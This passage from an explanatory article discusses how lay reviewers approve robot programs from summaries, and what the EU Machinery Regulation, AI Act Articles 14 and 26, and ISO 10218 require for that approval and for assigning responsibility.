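Software can produce this table by calculating the speed of every move in both versions and displaying the rows that differ. The operator can then see that the arm will come down faster beside the hands of whoever refills the tray, but still below the site's limit. The software should also add a line showing whether anything else has changed.

When reviewers read only the differences, ten small, reasonable changes can add up to a program that nobody would have approved as a whole. A site should have someone read the complete summary again after a fixed number of changes or once a year, whichever comes first.

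### What the rules require

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the EU's 2006 directive. Many guides still give 14 January, the date in the original publication, which the EU later corrected, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. Several of its requirements bear on approval:

- **Limits.** The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard.
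- **Human error.** Reasonably foreseeable mistakes during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. Misreading a summary is surely foreseeable.
- **Software.** The machine must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration.
- **Versions.** The log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. A task program like the tray program may not count as safety software, so a site should keep its own record.
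- **Explanation.** Where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy must communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, including what it will do and why.

The last requirement comes closest to a rule about summaries, but it doesn't specify what the explanation must contain or how anyone should check it against the code. It also may not cover frozen programs, such as the tray program, because they don't evolve. It applies more naturally to a robot that rewrites its code during a job, as RoboRepair does. Such a robot must also stay within its defined task and movement space, however it changes its behaviour.

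Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires designers of high-risk AI systems to enable people to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override it and stop it. The article doesn't mention summaries of code, though a lay reviewer could hardly interpret a robot program correctly without one.

Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery, because in July 2026 the European Union moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where those duties apply. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that the Act classes as high-risk and that is either a safety component of a machine or the machine itself. A chatbot that drafts a program for an engineer to test and freeze may well fall outside these requirements.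 EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The Commission has to carry over Article 14 but not Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 is arguably the more important of the two for a lay reviewer. Under the amended AI Act, organisations that use AI must still support their staff's understanding of it, taking account of their technical knowledge, but the Act doesn't require any particular level of understanding.

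The robot standard ISO 10218 keeps people in control mainly through equipment, such as emergency stops and, in manual mode, a switch that someone must keep holding for the arm to move. This equipment works just as well when the operator has read a false summary, as long as they realise in time that something is wrong.

### Who is responsible

Most duties in the Machinery Regulation fall on the manufacturer, which can be the integrator that assembled the robot cell. A site can take on these duties if it makes a "substantial modification". This is roughly a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need new protection. A new program for moving plastic caps is unlikely to qualify, but one that has a fenced robot pass parts to a person might. Employers have separate duties to give workers safe equipment, whoever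 wrote the program.

Approving a summary does not make the lay reviewer responsible for the code, but after an accident their signature may be the easiest thing to find. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. An operator who approved a summary saying "It moves at 0.8 m/s" had no way to discover that the code set the speed to 1.2 m/s.

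The approval record can state what each person vouched for. The engineer confirms that the summary matches the code, and signs for the tests and the enforced limits. The reviewer signs for the purpose, the place and the people nearby, and confirms that the behaviour described is acceptable. The site's management takes responsibility for giving both of them enough time and for accepting a "no" from the reviewer, even when the only reason is that the summary was hard to understand.
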